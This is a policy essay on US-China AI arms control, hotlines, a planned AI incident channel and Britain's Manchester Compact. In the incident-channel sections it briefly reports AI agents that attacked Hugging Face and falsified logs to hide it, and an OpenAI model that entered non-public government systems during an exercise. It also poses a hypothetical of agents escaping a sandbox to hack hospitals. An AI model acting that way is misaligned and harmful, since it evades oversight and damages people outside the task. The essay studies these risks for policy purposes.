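NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quotes Harris, known as a China hawk, as saying in July that a treaty would probably have to be "on the table". The negotiators' pessimism does not mean they think a treaty is unnecessary either. A direct deal between two presidents would not need Senate approval, but would be easier to abandon. The 2015 agreement with Iran was never ratified as a treaty, and President Trump left it without asking Congress.

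Some American opponents of AI arms control expect China to cheat. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that Beijing wants an agreement because American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Soviet behaviour lends this some support, since the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. This is a strong argument against limits that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against an agreement with intrusive inspections, like the INF Treaty.

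Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, gives an almost opposite account of Chinese attitudes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), he says Chinese officials naturally see any limit the United States proposes as "a trap". At the 2024 talks, they dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to US export controls. Both accounts can be partly true, since a government may like rules that would mainly restrain its rival but distrust those that would restrain itself.

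China has voiced concern that American AI leaders' recent calls for a slowdown are meant to stop it from catching up, according to a commentary in the Observer.

Chinese views may be changing, though. Center says more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, and the country's leaders speak about them more openly. He adds that having several capable models of its own has made China more confident. The writer Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that people he met at Chinese companies and research institutes raised AI safety unprompted, which he had not expected from what Biden administration officials had told him. These are impressions from conversations, and neither man could say what Xi would sign. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not yet set on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it into a race.

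American leaders show little sign of wanting binding limits either. In the RAND model's terms, Trump acts like a leader who values victory highly and expects little harm from the risk, which makes racing the better choice whatever China does. Many of his critics in the AI companies disagree more with his estimate of the risk than with that logic.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends regular dialogue with Beijing and voluntary norms, but says American negotiators should not accept binding commitments or verifiable metrics under any circumstances. Its model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it values for keeping the two governments in contact during crises rather than for producing treaties. The hotline opened in August 1963, the same month the two governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

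## Agreements without verification

The best-known confidence-building measure is the hotline. Unlike an arms control treaty, it limits neither side, so there is much less to check.

Washington and Moscow wanted a hotline because they had communicated so slowly during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to Lawfare, an American journal on law and national security, the Soviet embassy in Washington had to hand its messages to a telegraph company's runner. The hotline helped in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American naval ship during the Arab-Israeli war and President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American warplanes flying toward the ship were going to help it, not to join the fighting. The United States used the hotline again during the 1973 war, but still put its forces on a higher nuclear alert. The hotline did not slow the arms race either, and the Soviet stockpile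 of warheads grew almost tenfold between 1963 and 1986.

Nobody can count the wars that hotlines have prevented. *Call Me, Maybe?*, a review by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found a clear theory of how hotlines should help but little evidence that they do.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with American and Soviet warships that harassed each other. Captains had to keep their distance, signal their manoeuvres and stop practising attacks on the other side's ships, and the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement was closer to arms control than the hotline because it restricted conduct, though it did not limit how many ships each country could build. It needed no inspectors, since the crew of a threatened ship could see the violation. But it could not stop a government from causing a collision on purpose, as when two Soviet warships bumped two American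 ones in 1988 in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that years of such talks had made the agreement possible. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, Robert Daly of the Wilson Center called it the first kind of nuclear agreement the United States has had with China.

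Neither country could easily tell if the other broke this promise. A missile carries no sign of whether a person approved its launch, and the evidence would be inside command networks that both governments keep secret. The two leaders announced no penalty for a violation. The promise is believable mainly because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The promise also would not stop a leader from following bad advice from AI. In research cited by War on the Rocks, some language models, including one from DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

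Trump and Xi discussed a broader version in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two different wordings. One would involve humans in any military decision that AI makes, while the other says that no "major military operation" would start without a human. The first would apply to a drone choosing its own target, but under the second a general could approve an offensive and then let software choose the targets.

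The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting recorded this understanding. China's foreign ministry wrote only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when a reporter asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

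If China sent out a swarm of drones that chose their own targets, the United States might eventually discover this by examining captured drones. But China could reply that it had never agreed to Bessent's version of the agreement, and the United States would have no written text to prove otherwise.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The Trump administration held its first official AI dialogue with China in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two armed forces planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be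 "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Before the November round, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and wanted either government to be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, proposes a more demanding agenda: a shared definition of major risks, rules on which incidents governments must report and how fast, and measures for dealing with a government that fails to report. The commentary is not an official negotiating position, but it suggests that some people close to the Chinese side want more than a hotline.

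It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still described it as upcoming. Neither government is known to have confirmed afterwards that it was held.

Either government could hide an incident that happened in one of its own companies' data centres. An incident that damaged computers in the other country would be harder to hide, though the victims might not know whose AI system had caused it. Neither government has publicly defined an "incident" or said what would happen if either failed to report one.

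### If the channel had to be used

Suppose an American company is testing thousands of AI agents when some of them escape and break into the computers of a Chinese hospital group, forcing several hospitals to close. A milder incident already occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

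If an AI agent escapes from an American company, the company has to notice before anyone can warn China. That may take a while, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The company then has to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require companies to report such incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Without those rules, the company might delay its report while its lawyers discuss whether to disclose the incident.

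American officials would also need somebody in Beijing to answer their calls. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, logogram recalls that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, but calls require 48 hours' notice, and China did not use the link during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States. A new AI channel with its own technical staff could be faster, but Chinese leaders could still tell the Chinese staff not to answer.

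Now suppose that Beijing answers, and the Americans say the attack was an accident. An attacker would say the same thing. Let $p$ be the probability Chinese officials gave to a deliberate attack before the call, $a$ the chance that an attacker would send this message, and $b$ the chance that an innocent government would. After the call, the probability of a deliberate attack is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

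With the invented values $p = 0.3$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, the call lowers the probability only from 30 to 28 per cent.

The Americans could do better by sending evidence that an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the accounts and network addresses the agents had used, when they had entered each system, and how to stop them. Chinese technicians could compare this with the hospitals' own records. If an attacker would share such evidence 10 per cent of the time and an innocent government 60 per cent, the probability of a deliberate attack would fall to about 7 per cent. An innocent government would not always share the evidence because it might reveal software flaws that American intelligence agencies use, or how capable an unreleased model is. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

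A good exchange of evidence could stop the Chinese government from retaliating against an attack that never happened, but it would not require the American company to stop its tests or fix its sandbox. Chinese officials would have to take the US government's word that any repairs had been made, and they would be less likely to believe the same explanation if there were a second incident.

The channel would help even less if the agents ran on an open-weight model. A criminal in a third country could download a Chinese model and use it to attack American hospitals. The Chinese government could truthfully reply that it knew nothing about the attack and could not stop it.

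### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider agreement when his country leads the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for what Burnham calls a Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
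- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026, after receiving a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had concluded, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It wrote that self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that today's safety techniques have significant limitations. There is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", it said, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

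The letter gives good reason to want the first principle, but also reason to doubt that governments could keep it. A government can sincerely promise to keep AI under human control without knowing how to do so. If it failed, people might find out only when an AI system resisted them. An observer could more easily recognise a breach of the second principle, but only after learning of the incident a developer had concealed.

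Of the compact's four principles, independent checks on developers come closest to verification, because outside experts could produce evidence about the other three. But the experts would be checking companies, not governments. If every country chose its own experts, the United States and China would each have to trust the other's choice. Tests by foreign experts would be more convincing, and Britain has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute. However, companies or their governments would have to give the foreign experts access.

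Burnham has not proposed a penalty for breaking the compact. The G20 has no inspectors, and its leaders' declarations don't bind their governments. In 2009 the leaders promised to phase out inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies, but they never agreed on which subsidies were inefficient. China and the United States let other governments' experts review their subsidies in 2016, so the G20 can persuade rivals to accept some scrutiny, but large subsidies continued.

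The compact could still change in negotiation. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Burnham admits that the world cannot wait for the Manchester summit in November 2027. Trump has rejected what he calls globalist regulation of AI, so an agreement he would sign may contain little more than the four principles.

### A step towards limits, or a substitute for them?

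Supporters of confidence-building measures hope that verified limits will follow. The history of European military exercises is good evidence for this. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries from both sides of the Cold War agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead. Inviting foreign observers was optional. In 1986, in Stockholm, the same countries lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and gave each other the right to inspect at short notice. The Soviet Union, which had long resisted such inspections, accepted more of them in the 1987 INF Treaty. In 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited their tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe.

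Those limits came 15 years after the first announcements, and the announcements were probably not the main reason for them. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, wanted to reduce tension and military spending. But his negotiators already had a number to lower and ten years of experience with announcing exercises.

Biological weapons are the best case for the view that exchanging information does not lead to inspections. In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union continued its secret weapons programme. Negotiators later spent six years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials doubted that inspections would catch cheats and worried about trade and defence secrets, so the yearly reports did not cause the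 rejection. Four decades after the 1986 agreement, however, the convention still has the reports but no inspections.

The record between China and the United States is also discouraging. Since 1998 their armed forces have had a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Koh uses it as one of the examples for an AI dialogue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The agreement may well have prevented some accidents, but it has not led to limits on either navy.

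War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, and that governments can easily abandon them. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm agreement.

These measures can only replace verified limits if governments might otherwise have agreed to some. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, the incident channel is not displacing a stronger agreement for now. It could do so later if a disaster made leaders willing to accept limits, but they pointed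 to the channel as proof that they had already acted.

Perry World House sees more room for cooperation where AI and nuclear weapons meet than in most other areas of AI or nuclear weapons policy. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command systems than for frontier models, which companies can deploy within days.

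The closest AI equivalent of announcing a military exercise would be announcing a large training run, which Washington and Beijing have not agreed to do. Governments could later lower the threshold for announcements and add inspections, as they did for military exercises in Stockholm. The Chinese commentary's proposals for the incident channel would at least give later negotiators a definition and a deadline to tighten, while the Shenzhen understanding would give them only Bessent's account of a conversation.
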